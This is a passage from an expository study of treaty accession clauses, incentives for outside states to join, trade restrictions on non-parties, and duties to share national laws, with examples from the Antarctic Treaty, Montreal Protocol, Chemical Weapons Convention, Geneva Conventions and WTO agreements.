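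At the end of 2024, the Antarctic Treaty had 58 parties, of which 29 had a vote. Some states gained a vote much faster than others. Poland acceded in 1961 and gained its vote in 1977. India, which had already sent expeditions, acceded in August 1983 and gained its vote less than a month later.

The voting parties decide by consensus whether a state has met the research requirement, so each of them has a veto. At their 2024 meeting in Kochi, they could not agree to give a vote to either Canada, a party since 1988, or Belarus. The arrangement still has an advantage over a veto on membership, because Canada and Belarus remain bound by the treaty's rules while they wait.

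### The clauses compared

The times in this table run from the deposit of the instrument unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Clause and example | Who decides | What the newcomer must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to every state (migrant workers convention) | The newcomer alone | That it is a state | Three to four months |
| Open to a listed class (Vienna Convention) | The newcomer alone, if it is on the list | Membership of a listed organisation, or an invitation from the General Assembly | Thirty days |
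| Open, with objections (Apostille Convention) | Each party for itself; silence counts as consent | Nothing, unless a party has doubts | About eight months |
| Open, with acceptances (Child Abduction Convention) | Each party for itself; silence counts as refusal | Whatever each party wants to see | Two to three months after each acceptance |
| By invitation (North Atlantic Treaty) | All parties, unanimously | That it is European and can contribute to security | From application, 11 months for Finland and 22 for Sweden |
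| On negotiated terms (WTO) | The members, by consensus in practice | Laws that fit WTO rules, and signed market-access agreements | From application, about 10.5 years on average for those that finished |
| Open, with status fixed by date (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | The newcomer alone | For nuclear-weapon status, a test before 1967 | Bound on the day of deposit |
| Open, with a vote to be earned (Antarctic Treaty) | The newcomer for membership, if it belongs to the United Nations; the voting parties for a vote | For a vote, substantial research | Bound on the day of deposit; the vote took India under a month and Poland 16 years |

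### Whether a notice should be enough

Entry by notice is fast and costs little. A foreign minister can sign an instrument of accession in an afternoon, whereas Ethiopia has spent more than two decades on working party meetings, market-access talks and legal reviews to join the WTO. The difference matters most for poor countries with few trade lawyers. It also matters to existing parties when a treaty bans a harmful activity, because an applicant can lawfully continue that activity until they admit it.

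Joining by notice also puts states on more equal terms. The newcomer accepts the same text as everyone else, and no party can demand concessions for letting it in. In WTO negotiations, by contrast, the applicant has to change its laws and lower its tariffs, but the members do not have to offer anything new in return. Greece could make Macedonia's entry into NATO depend on a change of name only because Article 10 gave it a veto.

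The main worry about entry by notice is that a state may join without meaning to comply. North Korea acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement, the country gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended that notice in June, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and has since tested nuclear weapons.

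A stricter entry procedure probably would not have prevented this. A government that plans to cheat can pass whatever law the parties ask for and then ignore it. Reviewing laws before entry is more useful for finding states that intend to comply but are not ready, such as those that have not yet banned the product or authorized anyone to inspect factories. Accession also obliged North Korea to accept the inspections that exposed its breach. If the parties had kept it out, they would have had less legal basis for demanding inspections.

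When a state can join by notice, the existing parties also lose bargaining power, because they cannot make its entry depend on reforms. That loss would matter to WTO members, who have used accession to obtain changes across whole legal systems. Some applicants value the pressure too. According to WTO officials, Ethiopia's trade minister told the working party that membership would guard her country's reforms against reversal. A government that could join by notice would have less reason to complete such reforms first, and its opponents at home could more easily postpone them.

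How much the parties lose depends on what membership gives the newcomer. WTO members gain access to each other's markets and NATO members gain a promise of defence, so the existing parties have something valuable to withhold. The match treaty offered very few such benefits, since a state could not regain a market for white phosphorus matches by joining. If the parties had demanded reforms before admitting Japan, Japan could have stayed out and kept making the matches. An insincere member would also have gained little, although its accession might have led the other parties to believe that it had stopped production.

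A treaty that bans trade with outsiders is more open to abuse, because a state could join by notice just to regain its suppliers. Its drafters could still allow accession by notice if they kept the trade benefit separate. The ban would bind the newcomer from the date of accession, but the parties would restore trade only once it had passed an implementing law and inspectors had confirmed that its factories had stopped, which would give its government a reason to act quickly.

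## Why outside states join or stay out

An open accession clause allows outside states to join a treaty but doesn't give them a reason to. Some treaties that any state can join have nearly 200 parties, while others have fewer than 80. The paperwork is about the same for all of them, so the difference has to come from what governments expect to gain or lose by joining.

### Party counts under open clauses

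Any state may join the five treaties in this table.

| Treaty | Subject | Parties | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 198, including the European Union | 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Banning chemical weapons and destroying stockpiles | 193 | August 2025 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Banning antipersonnel landmines | 162 | May 2026 |
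| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Controlling exports of conventional weapons | 118 | August 2026 |
| Environmental Modification Convention (1976) | Banning the hostile use of techniques that alter the environment | 78 | March 2026 |

Only four states were outside the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 2025, according to the *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) by the OPCW, which administers the convention. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. Egypt has long refused to join unless Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Sudan has no such objection. In AFP's December 2017 report *S. Sudan to join Chemical Weapons Convention*, a South Sudanese foreign ministry official said the country had "no reason to sit on the fence" and had almost finished joining. It was still outside nearly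 eight years later, probably because a government emerging from civil war had more urgent business.

The Environmental Modification Convention, at the other end of the table, bans attacks that manipulate natural processes, for instance by causing earthquakes or changing the weather. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, lists 48 signatories, 16 of which never ratified. Half of the 78 parties were outside states that joined by accession. But Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), in *ENMOD*, count only nine new parties in about twenty years. They are legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which encourages states to join.

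This convention forbids only attacks that damage another party, so a state that stays out has no protection under it. Few states joined for this protection because hardly any government expected an enemy to use the weather as a weapon against it. Critics said from the start that the banned techniques had little to do with real warfare. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken argue that science has since made such attacks more plausible. In October 2024, Nigeria and the member states of the European Union pledged to consider acceding.

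The convention has also had little organised support. Its parties last held a review conference in 1992. When the UN Secretary-General asked in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than the required ten said yes, according to ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026). By contrast, the OPCW has had a plan since 2003 to recruit the remaining states. Its staff contact them individually and invite them to the parties' annual conference. This attention has probably helped, but governments also cared more about chemical weapons from the start, which is partly why they paid for an organisation to deal with them.

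Participation can also be uneven between regions. Solmirano (2026) reports in *Arms Trade Treaty Status of Participation* that Asia has 25 per cent of the world's states but only 9 per cent of the treaty's parties, while Europe has 22 per cent of the states and 34 per cent of the parties.

Security concerns can lead governments to opposite decisions about a treaty. Lebanon had shown interest in the Mine Ban Treaty since the early 2000s but gave its security situation as the obstacle. It acceded on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Lebanon said it had never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and it had thousands of mines laid by others to clear. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025, mainly citing their own security. They wanted the option of using mines to defend their territory.

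### The advantage of staying outside

If a treaty protects something that every country shares, such as the ozone layer, an outside state can benefit without contributing. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), using a mathematical model of identical countries. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the model, many countries joined only when cooperation added little to what they would have done anyway, and only a few joined when it could achieve a great deal.

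A simple version of the model has ten countries that can each cut pollution. Every unit that one country cuts is worth 1 to each of the ten, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than the 1 it gains. The members of a treaty also consider each other's benefit, so if there are *m* members, each cuts *m* units. The payoffs are then:

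- for a member, *m*² + (10 − *m*) − *m*²/2
- for an outsider, *m*² + (10 − *m*) − 1/2

Without a treaty, each country gets a payoff of 9.5. If all ten join, each gets 50. But a country that then leaves gets 81.5, because the other nine still make large cuts and it no longer has to. Countries therefore keep leaving until only three remain. Each of the three gets 11.5 and would get no more by leaving. A fourth country would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out.

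Real countries are not identical, and governments do not join treaties only for material gain. The model still explains why states that support a treaty's purpose may not join it. The result assumes that outsiders lose nothing else by staying out, which suggests that attaching some other loss to staying out could lead more states to join.

### How treaties restrict trade with outsiders

A non-party trade restriction bars or limits parties' trade in certain goods with states outside the treaty. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol is the best-known example. Its 1987 text, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required each party to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. From 1993, developing-country parties also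 could not export the chemicals to non-parties.

The article also covered products that contained the chemicals. The parties were to list these products and then stop importing them from non-parties. The list included refrigerators, car air conditioners and most aerosols. The parties also had to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell such goods from others.

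Later amendments widened the restrictions. The current text (UNEP's *Article 4*) bars every party from exporting the controlled chemicals to non-parties. Under paragraph 9, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. A government that joined in 1989 but ignored the later amendments therefore risked its trade in the substances they added.

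Under an exception in paragraph 8, the parties may trade with an outside state if their meeting determines that the state fully complies with the protocol's controls and has submitted data to prove it. The exception makes the article easier to defend as an environmental measure, because a state can keep its trade by complying, even if it has some other reason for not joining. But it has to accept the parties' judgment of its compliance without having a vote.

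The Chemical Weapons Convention has milder restrictions, which depend on how dangerous and how commercially useful a chemical is. It divides the chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned since the convention entered into force in April 1997 |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas also used in inks | Banned since April 2000 |
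| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics | Exports allowed if the receiving government certifies that the use is peaceful |

Countries trade some Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, so a complete ban would have been much more expensive for both parties and outsiders. Restricting trade with outsiders has also come up in negotiations on plastics. *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* urges the negotiators to consider banning imports of plastic materials, products and wastes from states outside the treaty, because those states could otherwise benefit from it without sharing the costs.

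### A tipping point among ten states

Trade restrictions become stronger as a treaty grows, because each new party is one more market closed to outsiders. Suppose that ten equal states all trade with each other, and that trade with each partner is worth 1. Joining a treaty costs a state 4, and parties and non-parties cannot trade. If *k* of the other nine states have joined, the tenth can trade with those *k* by joining or with the other 9 − *k* by staying out. Its gain from joining is therefore:

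(*k* − 4) − (9 − *k*) = 2*k* − 13

| Other states already in | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 | −13 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | −7 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With the trade restriction, a state gains by joining once seven others have joined, and the ninth and tenth states to join each gain more than the one before. Without the restriction, a state can trade with all nine others whether or not it joins, so joining always leaves it 4 worse off.

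The restriction does not help the treaty reach seven parties. At that size, each party has only six others to trade with and would gain 1 by leaving, so the group could shrink again before an eighth state joined. A minimum number of ratifications for entry into force reduces this risk, since no state has to give up trade until enough others have committed. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Another theoretical study, Barrett's *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), similarly found that a credible threat to stop trading with outsiders could sustain full participation if enough countries joined at the start.

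Paying states to join also helps. If a fund covered half the cost, a state's gain from joining would be 2*k* − 11, where *k* is the number of other members, so the state would benefit once six others had joined.

The example leaves out the value of the ban itself. When all ten states have joined, each is left with 5, compared with 9 if there had never been a treaty, so the restriction is worth having only if the ban is worth more than 4 to each state. The example also treats all states as equal, although the accession of one very large market could matter more than that of twenty small ones. And it assumes that parties stop trading with outsiders, though this costs them money and their own exporters may object.

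Most importantly, the example stops all trade, whereas real treaties restrict only certain goods. If those goods made up a fifth of the trade between each pair of states, the gain from joining would be 0.4*k* − 5.8, so a state would still lose 2.2 by joining even when all nine others had joined. A government with a strong reason to stay out can easily bear such a small restriction.

### Whether the restrictions brought states in

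The Montreal Protocol has the strictest trade rules of the five treaties and the most parties, but this alone does not show that the rules caused the accessions. South Korea's accession is better evidence that trade rules can have this effect. *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (Duncan Brack, 1996) describes how the country first expanded its CFC production and then joined because it feared losing export markets. South Korea exported cars and refrigerators, and it acceded in February 1992, fifteen months before the parties had to stop importing the listed products from non-parties.

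It is less clear why China and India joined. Both had large domestic markets, and both objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In June 1990, the parties agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The fund and the trade restrictions both encouraged them to join, and manufacturers were also finding substitutes for CFCs, so it is impossible to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

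The 2016 Kigali Amendment gives some reason to doubt that the trade restrictions were always necessary. It limits hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators but warm the climate. The ban on trading these chemicals with states that have not accepted the amendment does not begin until 2033, yet more than 150 parties have already accepted it. Some may be acting early because they expect the ban. But by 2016 the parties also had nearly thirty years' experience with the protocol, a fund that paid for much of the work, and an industry used to changing its chemicals.

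The clearest evidence for the Chemical Weapons Convention comes from the United States, which signed in 1993. As the convention neared entry into force, US chemical manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, and the government ratified it four days before it took effect. The estimate came from an industry lobbying for ratification, and the government had its own reasons for wanting the treaty. Still, the trade rules gave senators who cared little about disarmament a commercial reason to vote for it.

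The trade restrictions have not persuaded the remaining outside states to join. Israel and Egypt regard chemical weapons as part of a wider dispute about security in the Middle East, and a limited loss of trade in chemicals is unlikely to change their minds. North Korea trades very little with anyone. Syria was in a similar position until 2013, when it joined under pressure from the United States and Russia. AFP reported that it avoided threatened American air strikes by joining. The threat of force got Syria to join when the trade restrictions had not, but most treaties could not and should not depend on such threats.

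A trade restriction seems to work best on a country like South Korea, which wants to sell the restricted goods abroad and has no strong reason to stay out. The match treaty's import ban gave outside manufacturers no incentive to support joining, because it also applied to matches from member countries.

### How the peace treaties spread the Opium Convention

States can also make joining one treaty part of joining another. The International Opium Convention of 1912 required governments to control the trade in opium, morphine and cocaine. Twelve states signed it in The Hague, but Germany had a large drug industry and feared that production would move to countries that had not signed. The convention therefore listed 34 other states whose signatures the twelve would seek before bringing it into force. A similar condition had held up the ban on white phosphorus matches in 1905, and this one also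 caused delay.

A third conference in June 1914 allowed willing states to go ahead without the rest. By the end of 1915, the convention was in force for only five of them: China, the Netherlands, the United States, Honduras and Norway.

Under Article 295 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, a state that ratified the peace treaty automatically ratified the Opium Convention as well. The French government kept the record of these ratifications and sent a copy to the Dutch government, which treated it as a deposit of ratifications of the Opium Convention. When the Treaty of Versailles entered into force on 10 January 1920, the convention gained about a dozen parties, including Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The peace treaties with Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria contained similar articles.

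Under the peace settlement, states only promised to join the match treaty later, and Hungary did not do so until 1925. They joined the Opium Convention through the settlement itself, so governments had no second step to postpone. The settlement's article on the convention also gave each state twelve months to pass the necessary legislation, and Britain passed its Dangerous Drugs Act in 1920.

Joining in this way is weak evidence of what governments thought of drug control. Germany had lost the war and could not realistically refuse the peace treaty. Britain and France would hardly have rejected it over one article on opium. The method did not affect states outside the settlement. Switzerland, which was neutral and had its own drug manufacturers, did not join until 1925, and Turkey, a major opium producer, waited until 1933. Negotiators who wanted to copy the method would need another treaty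 that nearly every important state was about to ratify, and such treaties are rare.

### Starting small or admitting everyone

Trying to include every state can weaken a treaty, because negotiators may have to lower its demands until the most reluctant government will accept them. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth (the number of parties) and depth (how much the treaty requires them to change their conduct).

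In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal set out when drafters should restrict membership. They expected tighter entry rules when states are tempted to benefit without contributing, because members can then exclude those that will not contribute. They also expected tighter rules when governments are unsure of each other's intentions, because a demanding entry test deters states that do not mean to comply. But they expected more members when the main difficulty is dividing the gains, because a larger group has more ways to compensate those that lose.

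These were conjectures for others to test. In the same collection, Andrew Kydd applied the second to NATO's enlargement, arguing that the alliance's entry conditions helped it identify which applicants it could trust. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 agreements on economic, environmental, human rights and security matters and found that drafters generally fit a treaty's provisions to the problem they face. Her sample covers what states wrote into their agreements, so we cannot tell from it how many outside states a given accession clause would attract, which also depends on what happens after drafting.

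In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used a formal model to argue that a small group of the states most willing to cooperate should make a demanding agreement first, then admit others as they become willing to meet its terms. The resulting agreement would be deeper than if all the states had negotiated together from the beginning.

Suppose five governments want to cut a pollutant by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. If all five negotiate and decide by majority, they will settle on 30 per cent, the middle figure. If only the three that want the largest cuts take part, they will settle on 40 per cent. A fourth government that joins later has to accept that figure, provided the treaty does not let a majority lower it afterwards. Without that protection, newcomers could vote for a smaller cut, and the advantage of starting with a small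 group would be lost.

Starting an agreement with few members also has drawbacks. The reluctant states may be the largest polluters, and while they stay outside they can attract factories from member states. Latecomers may also resent rules they had no part in writing. China and India accepted the Montreal Protocol's main terms only after the parties had changed its financial terms.

Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), also a theoretical study, showed that earlier models produced a trade-off between breadth and depth by assuming that every member had to adopt the same policy. The trade-off disappears if members can take on different commitments. For example, the five governments could promise cuts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Admitting the most reluctant would then add its 10 per cent without reducing anyone else's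 cut.

The Montreal Protocol followed this approach to some extent. Under Article 5, developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. The delay made joining easier for them without changing the timetable for richer countries.

Gilligan's argument is less helpful when one country's weak commitment undermines another's strong one. A match factory that moved from France to a country with a ten-year exemption would still have exposed workers to white phosphorus, and its matches would have competed with those of French firms that had paid for safer materials. Drafters could vary the deadlines or give money to poorer parties, but they would also need to limit new factories and exports in exempt countries during the exemption. The original Article 4 partly addressed this by barring developing-country parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties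 from 1993.

### Whether treaties change states or select them

The states that join a treaty may be those that would have behaved well anyway, so a high number of parties does not prove that the treaty has changed much. Only eight of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 parties have declared a stockpile of chemical weapons. The others also accepted duties to pass laws and report on their chemical industries, but they had no weapons to destroy.

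Jana von Stein tested this possibility in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), using data on members of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial difficulty. Article VIII of the Fund's agreement bars a member from restricting payments for imports and other current transactions. A country can belong to the Fund for years without accepting this duty, so researchers can compare members that have accepted it with members that have not. Beth Simmons had found in 2000, using about three decades of such data, that countries that accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions. She concluded that the legal commitment influenced their behavior.

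Von Stein pointed out that a government that already intends to keep payments free is more likely to accept the duty to do so. Some of the reasons for that intention, such as the convictions of its finance minister, do not appear in any dataset. She therefore used a statistical method that estimates the decision to accept and the later conduct together, and allows the same unobserved causes to affect both. She found that the commitment itself had little effect, and that the governments that accepted it were mostly those already willing to comply.

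Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not and still found that the commitment reduced restrictions. Matching can make countries comparable only on characteristics that researchers have measured, while von Stein's method depends on assumptions about unobserved causes, and different assumptions could change its result. Simmons and Hopkins agree with von Stein that simply comparing parties with non-parties exaggerates a treaty's effect, but neither method establishes by how much. Findings about a rule on foreign payments also may not apply to a ban on weapons or dangerous products.

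Finland kept its antipersonnel mines until it acceded to the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, then destroyed about a million of them over the next few years. It probably would not have done so without the treaty, but it withdrew when it came to see the ban as a danger to its security. Syria declared a stockpile of chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors supervised the destruction of what it had declared. But a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for a sarin attack that killed scores of people in April 2017, according to AFP.

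A treaty that mainly attracts states already willing to comply can still be useful to its parties. A government that gives up a product needs to know which of its competitors have done the same, and an accession provides some evidence of that. The evidence is weaker if the state joined to escape a threat or regain lost trade, because it had a reason to join even if it didn't intend to comply. Restrictions on trade with non-parties can therefore increase the number of parties while making each new accession a less reliable sign of what the state will do.

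## What a duty to share laws requires

When a state accedes to a treaty, the other parties learn which rules it has accepted, but not what it has written into its own law. A duty to share laws requires each party to send in the text of that law. Article 2 of the match treaty left open details such as the deadline and the language, and later treaties have handled these in very different ways.

### How it differs from similar duties

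Suppose that Morland, the imaginary state in the solvent treaty, passes a Solvents Act and publishes it at home in the official gazette. People in Morland can then find the Act, but a foreign government has to learn that it exists and obtain a copy. A duty to share laws requires Morland to send the copy without being asked.

A report on results describes what a government has done, and it can mention a law without attaching it. Morland might write, for example, that its inspectors visited forty factories and closed three. United Nations (2016), a report on the law of armed conflict, drew on information that the Secretary-General had requested from member states and the Red Cross. The *Implementation Report Toolkit Guidance* (2019) is for governments that want to write their own reports on the same subject. A report is quicker to read than a statute, but its author can leave out an awkward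 exemption that a reader of the statute would notice.

Some treaties require governments to share draft laws with each other. If Morland circulated a bill in March and its parliament voted in June, other governments could ask for changes before the vote. A duty to share only enacted laws does not give them that opportunity.

A government may also have to let others review and judge its laws. China accepted a strong form of review in the 1912 Opium Convention, whose text is in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (1921). Article 16 required China to send its pharmacy laws to the governments that had treaties with it. Those governments would examine the laws and apply them to their own nationals in China only if they found them acceptable. China had no matching right to examine their laws.

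### Six choices for drafters

Anyone drafting a duty to share laws has to decide which texts it covers, whether it applies to existing or future laws, and whether governments send them before or after adoption. The drafter also has to decide who receives the texts, what language they are sent in, and what happens if a government sends nothing.

A duty to send "laws" may not cover the rules that matter most. Morland's Act might ban "hazardous solvents" and leave a minister to list them by regulation. Without the regulation, the other parties could not tell whether the ban covered the solvent named in the treaty. But if parties must send every related rule, a small ministry may struggle to collect them all, and the important ones may be hard to find among the rest.

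Most clauses cover both existing and future laws. If the duty covered only future laws, a state that banned a solvent ten years ago would have nothing to send, and its file would look the same as that of a state with no ban. If it covered only existing laws, the file would go out of date with the first amendment. Fewer clauses deal with laws that lapse, although a temporary ban can expire without any new text to send.

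Sending a draft gives other governments some influence, but parliament may change the bill before passing it, so a duty to send drafts works best with a second duty to send the final law. Sending only the adopted law is simpler and keeps a government's plans private, but by then a foreign objection is much less likely to succeed.

A treaty can require each party to send its laws to every other party (as the match treaty does), to one government that forwards them, or to an international office that keeps them in a public collection. A collection is more useful to a state that joins later, because that state can read all the laws in one place instead of asking each government for copies.

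Translation can cost more than delivery. Suppose twenty parties each pass one law, each in a different language. They need at most twenty translations if each party files one in an agreed common language, but 380 if each files only the original and every other government translates it separately. A common office could translate all twenty, but the parties would have to pay for it. They should also agree that the original prevails if the translation is wrong.

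Many treaties specify no consequence for a government that fails to send its laws. The government is in breach, and the other parties can complain. Drafters could provide for a public list of missing filings, or for withholding some benefit until the text arrives. Courts in the European Union go much further and refuse to enforce certain rules that a government failed to notify.

### The clauses of 1910 and 1912

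On 4 May 1910, a conference in Paris produced two treaties with different ways of sharing laws. One was a convention against what governments then called the "white slave traffic", the procuring of women and girls for prostitution. Article 4 requires the parties to send each other, through the French government, the laws they have already passed and any that "may in future be passed". The English translation is in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Convention for the Suppression of the White Slave Traffic* (1912).

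The trafficking convention tied law-sharing to accession more closely than the match treaty did. Under Article 8, a non-signatory joined by depositing a declaration with the French government, along with its relevant laws. The convention bound the new party six months later, so the others could read its laws before it took on any duties. Under the match treaty, a state that acceded had no duty to send anything for five years. Article 11 of the trafficking convention applied the same rule as Article 8 to colonies, whose laws had to accompany the notice that brought them in.

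The convention did not specify what the French government should do if a state sent a declaration without any laws. A state might have had none to send, since Article 3 allowed parties with inadequate laws to promise to propose better ones. Refusing such declarations would have kept out some of the states that most needed to change their laws.

When a court in one country wrote to ask a court in another for help, Article 6 required the letter to be in the receiving country's language or another agreed language, or to come with a certified translation. Article 4 contained no such rule for laws. A court needs to understand a request before it can act on it, but a ministry can file a statute it cannot read.

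The other treaty, the *International Agreement for the Suppression of Obscene Publications* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1911), used specialised offices instead of an intermediary. Article 1 required each government to name an authority to gather information about offences, help stop imports and communicate laws "which have been or shall be introduced". Article 2 allowed these authorities to write to each other directly, so a customs or police official could send a new law to the person abroad most likely to use it without waiting for two foreign ministries. The disadvantage was that no central office necessarily received a full set of laws.

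Non-signatories could also accede to the *Agreement for the Suppression of the Circulation of Obscene Publications* (1910), but they did not have to enclose their laws. The United States, which never joined the match treaty, was among the eight states that deposited ratifications in March 1911. It may have found this agreement easier to accept because the main obligation was to exchange information, and only so far as each country's laws permitted. Under the amended text, adopted much later, documents are deposited with the United Nations instead of the French government.

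Article 21 of the Opium Convention of January 1912 required the parties to exchange "administrative regulations" as well as laws, along with statistics on their trade in opium, morphine, cocaine and related drugs. Everything went through the Dutch foreign ministry. The statistics were due as quickly as possible, but the article set no date for sending the laws. Article 24, however, required governments to prepare the necessary bills within six months of the convention's entry into force.

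The parties needed to know each other's laws to carry out other parts of the convention. Article 3, for example, required them to prevent exports of raw opium to countries that had banned its entry. An exporting government could do this only if it knew which countries had a ban, and it could learn this from the texts sent under Article 21. The statistics could then show whether opium was still arriving in those countries. By contrast, a match inspector in France could do his job without seeing the Danish law.

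### The Geneva Conventions

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war and civilians. Every member of the United Nations is a party. Like the match treaty, they let states join by giving notice and require parties to share their laws. They are the best-known modern treaties with both rules.

Under Articles 60 and 61 of the First Convention, any state that did not sign can accede by writing to the Swiss Federal Council. The accession takes effect six months after the Council receives the notice, or immediately if the state is already in an armed conflict that the convention covers. No existing party has to approve. The other three conventions contain the same terms.

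Article 48 of the First Convention requires the parties to send each other their official translations of the convention and the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. In peacetime they send these through the Swiss government. During hostilities, enemies usually have no embassies in each other's capitals, so they use the Protecting Powers, neutral states that look after one side's interests in dealing with the other. The ICRC online casebook entry *Translation* lists the counterparts as Article 49 of the Second Convention, Article 128 of the Third and Article 145 of the Fourth. Article 84 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977 repeats the duty and adds that the parties must send the texts "as soon as possible".

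Soldiers and camp commanders usually read a convention in their own language, so a mistake in the translation can change how they treat prisoners. If governments share their translations in peacetime, another government can point out the mistake before it does any harm.

Article 48, adopted in 1949, sets no deadline for governments to share their laws, so a government can put off sending them. Its predecessor, Article 28 of the Geneva Convention of July 1906, covered a narrower range of laws but gave governments five years from ratification to tell each other what they had done to punish the ill-treatment of the wounded and misuse of the red cross emblem in wartime. The 1906 convention was signed less than twelve weeks before the match treaty.

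In its 2017 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that one article requires the Swiss government to tell every signatory and acceding state about an accession, while another requires it to tell only the parties about a denunciation, the notice by which a party leaves. The ICRC found no sign that the drafters had intended two procedures and concluded that the Swiss government would use the same one for both. This could not be checked against practice because no state had ever denounced any of the conventions.

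The duty to share laws has been less visible. An ICRC factsheet for governments lists the communication of translations and national implementing laws among the most important measures that the conventions require. The ICRC also runs a public database of national legislation and court decisions, which an ICRC manual recommends as a source of examples. The database makes the laws available even if governments neglect Article 48. Like the Basel bulletin, though, it does not show which laws governments sent to each other.

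Earlier Red Cross work shows how useful a collection of laws can be. By the 1880s, chemists and even barbers were using the red cross as a commercial sign. In 1934 the organisation published a collection of the laws that countries had passed to apply the conventions, particularly those against misuse of the emblem. Most of the laws passed under the 1929 convention dealt only with commercial misuse and left out the more dangerous kind, such as marking an ammunition dump with a red cross to protect it from attack. Each government could have truthfully reported that it had passed a law on the emblem, and only someone who read the texts would have noticed this gap.

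### TRIPS: finished laws in a shared collection

TRIPS is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Article 63.1 requires members to publish their laws, regulations and court rulings of general application on the subject in a national language. Article 63.2 also requires them to notify the laws and regulations to the TRIPS Council, the body of member governments that oversees the agreement. They need not send court rulings, but must be prepared to supply them if another member asks in writing.

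The Council settled the details in 1995. A member sends its main intellectual property laws in English, French or Spanish, the WTO's working languages, but may send less central ones in its own language. It should normally notify a new law within 30 days after the law enters into force, or 60 days if the law needs translating. This keeps translation costs down while still letting other governments read the most important texts.

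Article 63.2 also required the Council to look for ways to reduce the burden, including a common register with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that already collected such laws. Under a December 1995 agreement between the two organisations, the WTO passes the texts it receives to WIPO free of charge. WIPO now publishes its collection in a free online database, WIPO Lex. A lawyer in Kenya can use it to compare the patent laws of Brazil and Vietnam without writing to either government.

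Members also use the filings to question each other. In the Council's reviews of national legislation, one government can ask another in writing how a section of its law complies with the agreement, and the answers go on record. A law that seems adequate on its own may look weaker once its government has to explain an exception.

The duty is less effective when a government has no clear text to send. In the 1990s, India did not grant patents for medicines, but TRIPS required it to accept and store applications for them in the meantime. India said it had arranged this through instructions to its patent offices, which it had not published or notified. In 1997 a WTO panel found that the instructions were not a sound legal basis for storing the applications, and that failing to publish or notify them breached Article 63. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals, upheld the first finding but set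 aside the second because the United States had raised the point too late. Drafters who want to see how a rule works in practice therefore need to cover official instructions as well as statutes.

### Technical barriers to trade: drafts with time for comment

The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade covers compulsory rules for products, such as a safety requirement for toys. A government can write such a rule to protect children or to keep out foreign toys. Other governments are more likely to settle the matter if they see the rule before it takes effect.

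Under Article 2.9, a member must give notice of a proposed rule if the rule could significantly affect other members' trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the rule does not follow it. The member sends the notice to the WTO's secretariat, which circulates it. The notice names the products and briefly explains the rule's purpose, and the member supplies the full draft on request. The member must then allow a reasonable time for written comments, discuss them if asked and take them into account. The committee that oversees the agreement recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments.

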